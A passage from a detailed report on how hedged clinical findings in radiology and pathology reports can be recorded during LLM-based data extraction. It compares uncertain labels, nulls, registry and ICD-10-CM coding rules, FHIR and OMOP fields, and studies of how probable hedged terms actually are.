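| Clavicle | 9 of 233 | 2 | 16 of 300 | 10 |
| Elbow | 78 of 745 | 48 | 49 of 300 | 26 |
| Thumb | 38 of 393 | 21 | 48 of 300 | 40 |

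Altogether, GPT-4o found 147 of the 238 uncertain labels, or 62%. Overall accuracy could still be near 99% because uncertain labels were so rare. Newer models may well miss fewer hedges, but a developer who reports only overall accuracy wouldn't notice whether they do.

The researchers then trained two sets of image classifiers, one treating uncertain labels as true and the other as false. The average AUCs were 0.80 and 0.81 for the clavicle, 0.80 and 0.80 for the elbow, and 0.76 and 0.78 for the thumb. None of the differences for individual findings was significant.

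The experiment was unlikely to show a difference even if the handling of hedges matters, because the two sets of classifiers learned from almost identical data. Only 765 of the roughly 151,000 training and validation labels, or about 0.5%, were uncertain: 42 for the clavicle, 492 for the elbow and 231 for the thumb. The researchers acknowledge that low statistical power may explain the lack of a difference. They also didn't train a classifier that left the uncertain labels out, which would have been the closest test of null.

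### A "suspicious" label for cancer recurrence

In other projects the middle category is useful in its own right. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) presents SCRIBE, which searches years of hospital notes for signs that a patient's lung cancer has come back. SCRIBE labels each month that has notes as "recurrence", "suspicious" or "no evidence of recurrence".

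A recurrence needs support from a tissue sample, repeat lung surgery or radiotherapy that began at least six months after the original operation. "Suspicious", a category that standard cancer registries lack, covers unconfirmed cases with unclear scan findings or the start of an invasive work-up. The label therefore depends on what the doctors did as well as how they worded their notes.

SCRIBE uses the label in a second step, where the LLM reads the patient's whole timeline and judges whether each suspicion went away or led to a confirmed recurrence. The label also gives clinicians a list of the doubtful months, so they know which scans to look at.

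The error analysis supports keeping the "suspicious" label. The system missed 39 recurrences across two runs on different types of notes, and it had labeled 22 of them (56.4%) "suspicious". If the only options had been yes and no, those 22 would probably have been recorded as no, like any other negative case. A reviewer who checks the suspicious cases might find them, though the amount of work depends on how many patients without a recurrence also have the label.

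### What FHIR and OMOP provide

A hospital that wants to share hedged findings needs a place for them that other systems can read. Health Level Seven International (HL7) maintains FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records. A FHIR record of a diagnosis has a field called verificationStatus. In the current version of HL7's terminology it has six codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
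| unconfirmed | There isn't enough evidence to assert the condition |
| provisional | A tentative diagnosis that is still under consideration |
| differential | One of several possible diagnoses, usually mutually exclusive, that guide further tests and early treatment |
| confirmed | There is enough evidence to assert the condition |
| refuted | Later evidence has ruled the condition out |
| entered-in-error | The entry was a mistake |

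"Provisional" and "differential" are subtypes of "unconfirmed". "Likely liver metastasis" fits "provisional" fairly well, and "atelectasis versus consolidation" is a natural "differential". But the codes describe the state of the diagnosis, not the strength of the radiologist's wording, so "possible rib fracture" could be "provisional" too. Software may also merge the codes. HL7's draft *Mapping from Condition Verification Status to Canonical Status Codes for FHIR Resources* (2020) treats "provisional" as equivalent to "unconfirmed".

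FHIR also has an extension, data-absent-reason, for coding why a value is missing. HL7 still lists it as in trial use in the May 2026 build. The extension's codes include "unknown" for a value that should exist but isn't known, "temp-unknown" for one that may become known later, and "not-asked" for one the workflow never produced. Others include "not-applicable", "unsupported" and "as-text".

None of the codes means that a finding was hedged. "Temp-unknown" comes closest for a suspected metastasis awaiting a biopsy, but it would be just as correct for a blood test whose result is due tomorrow. Designers can't add a "hedged" code, because the extension accepts only values from HL7's list. They would have to define their own extension, which other hospitals' software wouldn't recognise without extra work.

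Researchers who pool hospital data often use the OMOP common data model, a standard database layout maintained by the OHDSI research network. The current version is 5.4, from September 2021, according to InterHop. Its NOTE_NLP table has a row for each term that software extracts from a clinical note. The term_modifiers field stores details such as negation and certainty in one text string. The term_exists field is a one-character flag that shows whether the patient "actually has or had the condition" (OHDSI, 2023).

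The rule for setting that flag determines how hedged findings are recorded. In a 2019 copy of the OHDSI wiki held by Medical Data Models, the flag is false if the term is negated, conditional, about someone else or only something to rule out, or if its certainty is "very low" or lower. In the copy of the conventions at UCLH, a London hospital trust, the flag is true for high, moderate and even low certainty. "Likely liver metastasis" and "possible rib fracture" would therefore normally both be flagged true, like a definite finding. Their hedges would be kept only in the modifier string, which is optional in HL7's guide to converting FHIR data to OMOP.

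OMOP has stricter rules for its main table of diagnoses. Under OHDSI's documentation, codes such as "question of" and "rule out" do not belong in that table and go in a general table of observations if they are needed for analysis. As a result, an uncertain diagnosis recorded as a code can be missing from the table where most researchers would look, while an equally uncertain finding from a note can be marked as existing.

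Analysis tools may not read even a carefully filled modifier string. According to a brief report from OHDSI (2023), neither Atlas, the network's main analysis tool, nor OHDSI's libraries of statistical methods work with NOTE_NLP. OHDSI's language-processing group has added a table, NOTE_NLP_MODIFIER, to help move extracted facts into the clinical tables, mainly by supplying details NOTE_NLP lacks, such as event dates and units.

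### When users collapse the third value

The main weakness of recording uncertainty is that most analyses eventually need a yes or a no, so someone has to convert the uncertain values, and how they do it can change the result.

Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, found an example in a benchmark from the author's earlier project. Models from five families had written reports on 30 chest X-ray studies under two prompts, A and B. Another LLM then labelled 14 items in each report as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned.

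The scoring reduced those four labels to two and counted "uncertain" as not positive. A hedged answer therefore counted as wrong if the reference was positive and right if the reference was negative, just as if the model had never mentioned the finding. When Kozłowski counted "uncertain" as positive instead, the comparison between prompts A and B reversed for one model family.

The benchmark had so many other faults that the reversal doesn't show which prompt was better. The two prompts for Claude were identical, four X-rays went to the models with black and white inverted, and nobody had checked the labelling LLM against human readers. Kozłowski withdrew all the performance claims. The audit still shows that a choice in the scoring code can reverse the result of a comparison. Readers couldn't have tested this with the released data, which contained only the final categories, such as true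 positive and false negative. Kozłowski proposes keeping the original labels and the rule for uncertain ones in separate fields, and never overwriting them with the derived score.

The CheXpert team also collapsed categories. Their validation radiologists rated each finding as present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, or absent, and the team reduced these four levels to two before scoring. In their table of label counts, the positive, uncertain and negative columns add up to all 187,641 studies for every observation, so the negative column must include findings that the reports didn't mention. Collapsing the categories did less damage than it might have, because anyone who downloads the labels can still find the uncertain ones and choose another policy for handling them.

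A null is safer in this respect because most software leaves empty fields out of calculations unless an analyst decides otherwise. An "uncertain" label needs an explicit rule, which can easily go unnoticed, as Kozłowski's case shows.

### Agreement between annotators

Critics also object that more categories make human annotators agree less, which weakens the reference standard. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because merging categories can never lower the percentage of matching labels. Suppose two annotators label 100 findings as yes, no or uncertain and agree on 85. In 10 of the 15 disagreements, one chose yes and the other chose uncertain. Merging "uncertain" into yes raises agreement to 95%, even though the annotators' readings of the reports haven't changed.

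A team that records yes, no and uncertain can report both figures. If annotators have only yes and no, each has to decide alone which one a hedged finding counts as, and a disagreement about "likely" then looks the same as one annotator missing a sentence.

The objection applies more strongly to fine scales. Earlier studies had found that experts gave inconsistent ratings when asked to put a number on each phrase, so Rabaey and colleagues instead asked six clinicians which phrase sounded more certain in each of 50 pairs. Agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Clinicians may therefore be able to rank hedges fairly consistently even if they can't agree on percentages.

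The extra category is also hard for software. CheXpert's labelling program had an average F1 of 0.77 for uncertain findings, compared with 0.90 for negated ones. Hoelzle and colleagues found that SCRIBE's first step worked better when the LLM answered a separate yes/no question for each label than when it picked one label from a list. That design may help here. For the liver finding, it would mean one field for whether the report states a metastasis outright and another for whether it hedges about one. They tested only one small model, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

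A fine scale of uncertainty is sometimes not worth the trouble. In a test of GPT-4o on arm and hand X-ray reports, researchers considered separating "probable" from "less likely", but the reports contained too few hedges to fill the levels.

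## The case for fixed rules that turn each term into yes or no

Most analyses eventually need a yes or a no, so an organisation can decide in advance which one each hedge means for its own purpose. It publishes these decisions as a list of terms that both human coders and software follow. "Probable" might then count as yes and "possible" as no, regardless of how an individual coder or model would have classified the case.

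Supporters of fixed rules think the purpose of the data should decide what a hedge counts as. A cancer registry has to know whether to count a patient, and a hospital has to report why a patient was there. Neither can do this with a null. US registries and hospitals both follow published rules for hedges, but the two sets of rules classify the same words differently.

### Which words make a cancer case

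Hospitals in the US Commission on Cancer's accreditation program follow the American College of Surgeons' *STandards for Oncology Registry Entry* (2026), known as STORE. The newest edition applies to cancers diagnosed from January 1, 2027. If a record describes a cancer only in hedged terms, the registrar can look the term up:

| Counts as a diagnosis | Does not count without more information |
|---|---|
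| apparently, appears, comparable with, compatible with, consistent with, favors, malignant appearing, most likely, presumed, probable, suspected, suspicious for, typical of | cannot be ruled out, equivocal, possible, potentially malignant, questionable, rule out, suggests, worrisome |

SEER, the registry program of the US National Cancer Institute, uses the same terms. *Ambiguous Terminology*, from NAACCR, the association of North American cancer registries, compares four lists, including SEER's and a Canadian one, and all four match. SEER did not change its list in the 2026 edition of its manual.

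Under these rules, a "probable" finding counts as a case and a "possible" one doesn't. "Likely" counts only in the phrase "most likely". Word endings can vary ("favored" is as good as "favors"), but synonyms don't count, and NAACCR warns registrars not to substitute "likely" for "most likely". An LLM could easily treat those two terms as the same, which is another reason to use ordinary code for the lookup.

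The noun after the hedge also matters. In the American College of Surgeons' examples, a chest X-ray "consistent with carcinoma" counts as a case, but one "consistent with neoplasm" doesn't, because a neoplasm can be benign. As an exception, a hedged result from cytology, the examination of loose cells, counts only if a positive biopsy or a physician's clinical impression supports it.

The college calls the lists "references of last resort". A registrar should first ask the physician who diagnosed or staged the tumour, then read the rest of the record, and use the list only if the answer is still unclear. In SEER's *Question 20240045*, a registrar asked about a prostate biopsy "suspicious for adenocarcinoma" in a patient whose urologist didn't consider it malignant. "Suspicious for" is on the list of terms that count, but SEER said to leave the case out because of the physician's opinion.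 Software that reads one pathology report and looks up the hedge does only the last step.

### Why a registry accepts some false positives

If "probable" counts as yes, some people without cancer will enter the registry, but counting only proven cancers would miss patients who never have a confirming test. The patient whose chest X-ray was "consistent with carcinoma" had refused any further work-up. Without a biopsy, the registry can count this patient only by relying on the wording of the X-ray report.

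Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel in a total. Suppose a registry receives 100 "probable" cancers, of which 80 are real, and 100 "possible" ones, of which 20 are real (the numbers are invented). The rule counts the 100 "probable" cancers, which gives the right total but includes 20 patients who don't have cancer and misses 20 who do. If every hedge became null and the registry counted only the yes values, it would miss all 100 real cancers. In practice the errors may not balance so evenly, and a correct total is little help to a researcher who wants to study the individual patients.

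When one report contains terms from both lists, SEER tends to count the case. SEER's *Question 20071114* (2007) concerns a mammogram report with "consistent with an inflammatory carcinoma" in the body and "suggesting" in the final impression. SEER told the registrar to accept "consistent with", the term that counts, and to use the mammogram date as the date of diagnosis.

Registries tolerate many more false positives at an earlier stage, when software selects reports for staff to read. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, not an LLM, to do this for the Kentucky Cancer Registry. On 418,516 reports not used in training (418,166 by another count in the paper), it produced 478 false negatives and 25,448 false positives.

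They chose that balance deliberately. They trained three versions with different weights on the two kinds of report:

| Weighting | Reportable reports missed | Non-reportable reports flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 15 to 1 | 0.3% | 9.7% |
| 30 to 1 | 0.2% | 12.8% |

The team wanted as few misses as possible while flagging less than 10% of the non-reportable reports, so they picked the middle version. Compared with the unweighted version, it missed roughly 3,200 fewer reports and wrongly flagged about 20,000 more, or about six false alarms for each miss avoided. The registry can tolerate this because a false alarm takes a staff member some time to read and doesn't by itself add anyone to the count.

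Hands and colleagues read 30 of the false positives. Nine contained reportable findings and had been mislabelled. The other 21 described skin and cervical conditions that registries don't count, non-reportable stomach and bowel tumours, and various findings with ambiguous terms. Hedges therefore caused some of the false positives, but the paper doesn't give the number. The team also read 30 of the false negatives and found nothing reportable in 26, which suggests that the classifier missed far fewer than 478 real cases.

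### Hospital stays and clinic visits

US hospitals and clinics report diagnoses with codes from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The current rules, which took effect on October 1, 2026, are in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) from CMS and NCHS, the federal agencies for Medicare and health statistics. The federal law HIPAA requires coders to follow these rules.

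For inpatients, the coder treats a diagnosis as if it were established when it is still described at discharge as "probable", "suspected", "likely", "questionable", "possible", "still to be ruled out" or a similar term. For outpatients, the coder leaves out the uncertain diagnosis and codes whatever is certain, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result. An inpatient discharged with "possible pneumonia" therefore gets the code for pneumonia, while an outpatient with the same wording might get the code for a cough.

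CMS and NCHS base the inpatient rule on the care the patient received. Doctors who suspect pneumonia order much the same tests, observation and first treatment as for established pneumonia, so the code describes the stay fairly well even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. The agencies developed the rule for inpatient reporting only, and note that an outpatient diagnosis may take two or more visits to confirm. A hospital has to account for the whole stay at discharge, while a clinic can code the cough now and the pneumonia at a later visit.

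The inpatient rule can mislead anyone who uses the codes for another purpose, because the pneumonia code also covers patients whose doctors only thought pneumonia was possible. If a physician gives two diagnoses as "either/or", the coder records both as confirmed, although the physician may have meant only one.

The registry list and the two coding rules treat common hedges as follows:

| Term | Cancer registry | Inpatient code | Outpatient code |
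|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | yes | yes | no |
| Suspected | yes | yes | no |
| Consistent with | yes | yes | no |
| Likely | no | yes | no |
| Possible | no | yes | no |
| Questionable | no | yes | no |

The coding rules also cover "other similar terms", so coders, unlike registrars, can apply their rules to phrases that aren't listed.

### The CT report under these rules

Under the registry list, "likely liver metastasis" in the invented CT report doesn't count as a cancer case, although "probable liver metastasis" would. The list matters here only if the patient's cancer isn't already in the registry. If it is, the registrar needs to determine how far the cancer has spread, and *Ambiguous and Definitive Terms for Determining Histology*, a SEER training presentation by Harrison and Van Dyke, directs registrars to separate lists in the staging manuals for that. The list doesn't apply to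 the rib fracture or the pleural effusion because they aren't cancers.

Coders can't use the inpatient coding rule to turn "likely liver metastasis" or "possible rib fracture" into yes from an imaging report alone. CMS and NCHS don't allow them to code an inpatient's abnormal X-ray or laboratory finding unless the provider, meaning the practitioner responsible for the patient's diagnosis, indicates that it is clinically significant. If the discharge summary also gives "likely liver metastasis" as a diagnosis, the coder records a metastasis. If only the radiologist mentioned it, the coder doesn't, but can ask the provider about it if the provider has ordered more tests or treatment.

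For an outpatient, the coder can code directly from the radiologist's final report, but only definite diagnoses. The coder leaves out both hedged findings and records the reason for the scan or the abnormal finding instead. If the report had said "liver metastasis" without a hedge, the coder could have coded it.

An extraction system that receives only the CT report therefore can't apply the inpatient rule correctly, whichever value it uses for hedges, because it lacks information on whether the patient was in hospital and what the treating physician concluded. It can pass on the hedged phrase so that someone with the rest of the record can apply the rule.

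### Where a null breaks the rule

Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to find cancer cases for its registry, and the LLM is set to return null for every hedged finding. A chest X-ray report that says "consistent with carcinoma" produces an empty field, although the registry rule requires a yes. If the software forwards only the yes values, the registry never receives the case. "Probable pneumonia" in a discharge summary has the same problem, because the coding rules require a code and the null produces none.

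A null does less harm when the rule would turn the term into "no". The registry leaves out a "possible carcinoma" whether the field contains "no" or is empty. For an outpatient, a null correctly leaves out the uncertain diagnosis, but the coder still needs to find the symptom or test result to code instead.

Supporters of null expect someone to check the record behind each empty field. That would fit the registry procedure well, since registrars are supposed to consult the physician before they turn to the list. But using null works only if someone resolves every null before the hospital submits its data.

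The same rulebooks allow for doubt in other fields. Hospitals must state whether each diagnosis was present when the patient was admitted. CMS and NCHS provide one code for records that don't contain enough information and another for cases where the provider can't tell. Coders may leave the field blank only for diagnoses on an exempt list. For cancers diagnosed from 2027, the American College of Surgeons is adding a code for equivocal results on the tumour test for microsatellite instability, so that registrars no longer have to record them as unknown. Neither field is used to decide whether to count a patient, so coders and registrars don't have to turn doubt into a yes or a no.

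### Odd exclusions and changing lists

Any list will produce some odd results. In SEER's *Question 20180104*, a physician had described an "almost certain melanoma" in a patient who would have no further work-up or treatment because of age. "Almost certain" isn't on the list, so the case doesn't count unless the registrar can find out more. Yet most people would read "almost certain" as stronger than "probable", and a rule for hedges ought to cover patients like this one, who will never have a biopsy. SEER gave the same answer for a scan showing "renal cell carcinoma until proven otherwise", and in SEER's *Question 20041078* for a breast mass with "the markings of malignancy".

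Doctors may not use these terms the way the list does. In SEER's *Question 20000277* (2000), a registrar passed on a complaint from radiologists and pathologists that they write "suggestive", not "suspicious", for a lesion that may be malignant. The list counts "suspicious" but not "suggests". SEER acknowledged that some mammography terms conflict with its list but didn't change the list.

The rules also differ within a single field of medicine. Harrison and Van Dyke count six lists of ambiguous terms and two of definitive terms in cancer registration, each for a different use. A 2026 update to the rules for recording a tumour's exact type moved "probable" and "most likely" to the definitive list but left "likely" as ambiguous. If a pathologist writes "carcinoma, likely small cell carcinoma", the registrar records small cell carcinoma only if a physician confirms it or treats the patient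 for it. Otherwise the registrar records only "carcinoma", the part the pathologist was sure of.

Lists also change. According to CISMeF's *NAACCR ambiguous terminology as basis for diagnosis*, an entry in a French catalogue of medical terms, "appears", "compatible with" and two other terms have counted only since 1998. More recently, SEER changed its rule on LI-RADS and PI-RADS, the scales on which radiologists grade suspicious areas in the liver and prostate. Its 2026 manual still gave liver lesions in the categories LR-4, LR-5 and LR-M as examples of reportable cases, but in April 2026 SEER adopted the American College of Surgeons' rule that a score alone does not make a case reportable.

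Registries did not all apply the new rule to the same cases. The Texas health department's *Cancer Reporting Guides* tell registrars to use it for the next liver or prostate case they work on and don't recommend reviewing earlier ones. A Texas registrar who recorded a 2025 liver scan in March 2026 could therefore count it on the score alone, while a colleague who recorded a similar scan in May could not. The Kentucky Cancer Registry's *Changes To The Manual* applies the rule to diagnoses from 2026 onwards. SEER won't correct the 2026 manual, so anyone who relies on it will still find the old rule.

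Even with a published rule, people don't always agree. Hands and colleagues had two registry specialists independently classify the same 600 pathology reports under SEER's 2024 guidelines. One judged 247 reportable and the other 219, so they disagreed on at least 28. Some of the disagreements may not have involved hedges, but a fixed list of terms doesn't remove the need for judgement.

Supporters can concede all of this and still prefer a list because its faults are visible. A researcher can look up that "almost certain" doesn't count, or that the rule for liver scores changed in April 2026, and allow for it. If an LLM decides what each hedge means, the boundary can move whenever someone rewords the prompt or replaces the model, with no record of the change. Auditors can also check a decision against the list without knowing anything about the model. Since 2007, the main US and Canadian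 registry bodies have used the same terms, so a "probable" lung cancer should count in both Texas and Ontario.

One weakness of fixed rules is that a bare yes hides the hedge, so nobody can apply a revised list of terms to old cases unless the registry has kept the original phrase. Registries once kept some of this information. According to the Kentucky Cancer Registry, in 2007 they added a field that marked diagnoses based on ambiguous terms, which analysts could use to exclude those cases, and another for the date of any conclusive diagnosis. The registries stopped requiring both fields in 2013.

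## How probable "likely" and "possible" are

Each way of recording a hedge depends on an assumption about how often hedged findings are true. If "likely metastasis" is right in about 80% of patients, whoever writes it, a null discards a good estimate, and a registry that counts the finding as a yes could estimate roughly how many of its cases are wrong. But if one radiologist's "likely" is right 90% of the time and another's only 50%, a yes hides that difference, and a stored probability of 0.8 is wrong for both.

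Some researchers have asked doctors what probability they attach to each phrase, and others have checked how often the hedged finding turned out to be present. Only the second method measures how probable a hedged finding is, but surveys are cheaper and more common.

### What people think the words mean

In a survey at Washington University in St. Louis, 59 radiologists and 115 patients chose one of five probability bands for each of ten phrases about metastatic disease. Ridley (2016), in *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear*, gave the median answers, including these:

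| Phrase | Radiologists | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 76–99% | 100% |
| Likely represent | 76–99% | 51–75% |
| Consistent with | 76–99% | 51–75% |
| Suspicious for | 51–75% | 26–50% |
| May represent | 26–50% | 51–75% |
| Cannot be excluded | 26–50% | 26–50% |

The radiologists put "likely" and "probably" in the same band, so their answers don't support the US registry list, which counts "probable" as a diagnosis but not "likely".

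Groups of doctors tend to agree with each other much more than individual doctors do. *Are We Speaking the Same Language?* (Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 32 radiologists and 42 emergency physicians at one hospital and found a significant difference between the groups on only one of 18 phrases, "compatible with". *Use of modifying phrases in surgical pathology reports* (Prieto, Vollmer and Shea, 2022) had 160 physicians rate six phrases from 1 to 10. Individual ratings varied widely, but pathologists and treating physicians didn't differ significantly as groups. Together they ranked "consistent with", "suspicious for" and "suggestive of" in that descending order.

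*Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports* (Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer, 2024) shows how widely doctors' interpretations can vary. It surveyed seven pathologists and 29 other doctors at a cancer centre in Jordan. The average scores for "suspicious for" were close, at 5.2 out of 10 for the pathologists and 5.6 for the other doctors. But some of the other doctors scored "favor" as 1 and others as 10. None of the pathologists would have started treatment on a diagnosis of "suspicious for" bone cancer, while almost half of the other doctors would have.

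Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, compared 33 radiologists with 67 other respondents. The two groups disagreed on 10 of 36 questions, and "probable" was one of the disputed words.

A researcher who pools thousands of reports by many radiologists can use an average to estimate how many metastases the radiologists thought they were seeing. The average is much less useful for working out what one radiologist meant in one report.

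### The chest X-ray ranking

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask the question. A presentation from the American College of Radiology describes a 2003 survey in which radiologists and referring clinicians agreed poorly when ranking 12 common terms. The presentation points out that it is hard to rank so many terms consistently.

Rabaey and colleagues avoided this problem by having LLMs compare two phrases at a time. They ranked the 42 phrases that Gemini had extracted at least ten times from sentences with hedged findings, and each LLM judged every pair ten times.

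Six clinicians judged 50 of the pairs. The two radiologists each agreed with the ranking on 80% of them, the internist on 86%, the oncologist on 72%, and the two general practitioners on 66% and 82%. The average was 78%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The ranking is therefore informative, but clinicians would reverse about one pair in five.

On average, the two radiologists who set the probability scale gave "less likely" 0.17 and "most likely" 0.84. With the constants that follow from these values (α = 0.089 and μ₀ = 24.89), a finding with a score of 30 gets:

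p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.089 × (30 − 24.89))) ≈ 0.61

The average across all hedged findings was 0.46, with 0.42 for pneumonia and 0.54 for atelectasis. Nobody checked these numbers against whether the patients actually had the findings. A value of 0.61 describes how certain a sentence sounds, so the finding might be present in far more or far fewer than 61% of such patients.

### How often hedged findings are true

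*Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) compared 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital with the patients' final diagnoses. Appendicitis was present in 4 of the 479 patients with negative reports (0.8%), 54 of the 152 with hedged reports (35.5%) and 335 of the 352 with positive reports (95.2%).

The study doesn't give a rate for any single word. Its hedged group included everything from "less likely" to "probable", while its positive group combined "likely" with outright statements of appendicitis. The US registry list treats "probable" and "likely" the opposite way.

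Recording all 152 hedged reports as yes would have produced 98 false positives, and recording them all as no would have produced 54 false negatives. Labeling them all "uncertain" would have given little information about whether a patient had appendicitis, since 35.5% of patients with hedged reports had it, compared with 40% of all patients. Reviewers could still have used the label to find the reports to reread.

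*Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms* (Christopher and Ku, 2018) gives rates for separate phrases. The study compared 367 reports on loose cells from the lymph nodes of dogs and cats with tissue samples from the same animals. Hedged diagnoses of cancer were right in 48 of 66 cases (73%). Unhedged diagnoses were right in all 94 cases that remained after the researchers excluded three in which they judged the tissue sample had missed the cancer.

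The rates for the more common phrases cover hedged diagnoses of every kind, including benign ones:

| Phrase | Times used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 15 | 87% |
| Consistent with | 14 | 86% |
| Compatible with | 11 | 82% |
| Probable | 43 | 77% |
| Suspicious | 19 | 74% |
| Cannot rule out | 7 | 29% |

"Possible" did better than "probable", but the samples are too small to show that it is more reliable. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 62% to 96% for "possible" and 62% to 87% for "probable". Only "cannot rule out" differed significantly from the rest.

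The same study also weakens the case for null by showing that a finding stated without a hedge isn't necessarily reliable. When pathologists called a node benign without a hedge, they were right in only 118 of 179 cases (66%). A null rule would have kept those answers and emptied the fields for the hedged cancer diagnoses, which were right more often. These results may not apply to CT scans of people, because the study examined lymph nodes in dogs and cats and included only animals that had both tests.

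### Testing the words against CT scans

In the largest test in people, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024, *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*) collected 2,662 chest X-ray reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, each paired with a report on a CT scan of the same patient taken within 12 hours. They used the CT report as the reference standard because CT shows more detail.

The researchers wanted to know whether the radiologists' wording was calibrated, meaning that findings the radiologists considered 30% likely, for example, were present 30% of the time. This required turning words into probabilities. The researchers used a survey of 142 radiologists to give each phrase a spread of probabilities rather than one number, because people use a phrase for a range of probabilities and differ over what the range is. Zewe reports in *New method assesses and improves the reliability of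 radiologists' diagnostic reports* that the spread for "may represent" is broad and centres on about 50%, while most of the spread for "consistent with" lies between 90% and 100%.

Wang and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 100 narrow bins and shared each report out among them according to its phrase's spread. The calibration error is then:

ECE = Σₘ pₘ |rₘ − gₘ|

For each bin m, gₘ is the average probability that the wording implied, rₘ is the share of findings that the CT reports confirmed, and pₘ is the share of the reports' total weight in that bin. The error is zero if gₘ equals rₘ in every bin.

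Findings that radiologists described with low-certainty words such as "possibly" were present more often than the words implied, and those described with high-certainty words such as "likely" were present less often. If that holds elsewhere, "possible" and "likely" findings differ less in actual probability than surveys suggest, which weakens the case for recording "possible" as no and "likely" as yes.

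The CT reports used as the reference also contain hedges such as "likely". Wang and colleagues handled these with the same survey-based spreads, so the test partly compares one set of hedges with another. A small LLM, Llama 3 8B, extracted the findings from both sets of reports, with about 97% accuracy on X-ray reports and 91% on CT reports.

### Hedges without doubt

Doctors sometimes hedge for reasons other than uncertainty. A radiologist named Hoang, quoted in Radiology Business' *What happens when radiologists hedge even when certain*, complains that some colleagues write "likely" or "possible" even when the diagnosis is certain. Hoang attributes this to inexperience, fear of being sued, and a belief that imaging is never definitive. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* adds that radiologists may also hedge to soften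 the impact of a finding or to leave room to reinterpret a condition that is still developing.

Radiologists also hedge negative findings out of habit. *Radiology reporting* lists "no definite" and "no obvious" among phrases that make a report less certain. A null rule that treated these as hedges would leave the field empty for "no definite pleural effusion", even though the radiologist may have meant that there was no effusion.

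Readers can't identify a habitual hedge from the phrase alone, but they sometimes can from the rest of the report. In the appendicitis study, two radiologists reread the 152 hedged reports without looking at the scans and tried to infer what the original radiologist had meant. They reclassified 33 as negative, including one that said appendicitis "cannot be excluded". Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. An LLM that reads the whole report might be able to make the same judgement, unlike a program that only looks up each hedge in a table.

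### Why the same word varies

Some of the variation comes from the writer. In the Boston reports, one radiologist often wrote "may" and another "likely", and their calibration also differed. A hospital that assigned "likely" a single probability would therefore overstate some radiologists' findings and understate others'.

How well radiologists' wording matches the actual probability also depends on the finding. The Boston radiologists tended to be underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection. For fluid in the lungs, Wang and colleagues' method recommended replacing "likely", and even "present", with "may".

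Doctors also consider what is at stake when they interpret a hedge. Jaber and colleagues used "cannot exclude" for a fungal infection and "cannot rule out" for pancreatic cancer. The phrases mean the same thing, but most respondents would have treated the infection and not the cancer. Jaber and colleagues suggest that respondents weighed the benefits and risks of treatment as well as the wording.

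Finally, the same hedge can be worth less in a hospital where the disease is rarer. In Bangkok, 13.7% of patients with appendicitis had hedged reports, compared with 16.6% of those without it. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the share of scanned patients who have the disease:

odds after a hedged report = odds before × (13.7 / 16.6)

When 40% of patients have appendicitis, this gives the 35.5% that the study found. If only 10% had it and radiologists hedged in the same pattern, a patient with a hedged report would have about an 8% probability of appendicitis.

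### An ordering or a local calibration

The surveys support a rough ordering. Radiologists place "cannot be excluded" well below "likely", and most doctors would also put "possible" below "likely". Finer distinctions, such as that between "probable" and "likely", are much less certain, and the outcome studies are too small or too coarse to settle them.

There is no good basis for a universal percentage. The proposed scales disagree even on the same phrase. A five-point scale by Panicek and Hricak, reproduced in the American College of Radiology presentation, sets "consistent with" at over 90%, while Prieto and colleagues propose using it for anything over 75%. These scales are also only guides for writing future reports, so they can't establish what "possible" meant in a report from 2019.

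When doctors use a defined scale, the numbers can be useful. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* describes two studies, one of appendicitis and one of prostate cancer, in which radiologists' scores on a certainty scale correlated strongly with later pathology. Christopher and Ku note that in human thyroid samples, "suspicious for malignancy" is a formal category with a 50% to 75% risk of cancer. An extraction system could reasonably store that range with the finding.

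For ordinary reports, a hospital would have to work out its own percentages. It could take every report with "likely liver metastasis", find the patients who later had a biopsy or a conclusive follow-up scan, and count how many had a metastasis. If the true rate is around 70%, the hospital would need about 80 patients to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. A large cancer centre could manage that for a few common combinations of phrase and finding, but not for 42 phrases and every finding in the schema. The result would also apply only to patients who had follow-up, who may differ from the rest.

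Until someone does that count, the hospital can store "likely" and rank it above "possible", but it has no sound basis for storing 0.8.

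## Whether models leave fields empty only where they should

A hospital that can't assign a reliable probability to "likely" may decide to leave the field empty. That protects the database only if the model returns null for hedged findings and still fills in those the radiologist stated plainly.

Researchers use the term "abstention" for declining to give a definite answer. To follow a null rule well, a model must abstain when its instructions require it, and it must leave the doubtful fields empty while still filling in the clear ones.

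Suppose 1,000 fields contain 150 hedged findings and 850 definite ones. Model A returns null for 120 of the hedged findings and 20 of the definite ones, while model B returns null for 120 hedged and 300 definite findings. Both models follow the instruction to leave hedged findings empty 80% of the time, but model B also discards far more definite findings. A model that left every field empty would follow the instruction every time but extract no data.

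No study appears to have measured both how often models leave hedged fields empty when they should and how often they do so when they shouldn't. The closest evidence comes from tests in which models had to decline to answer when they were unsure or the report had no answer, and from scores that flag doubtful extractions.

### A heart registry where the model rarely declined

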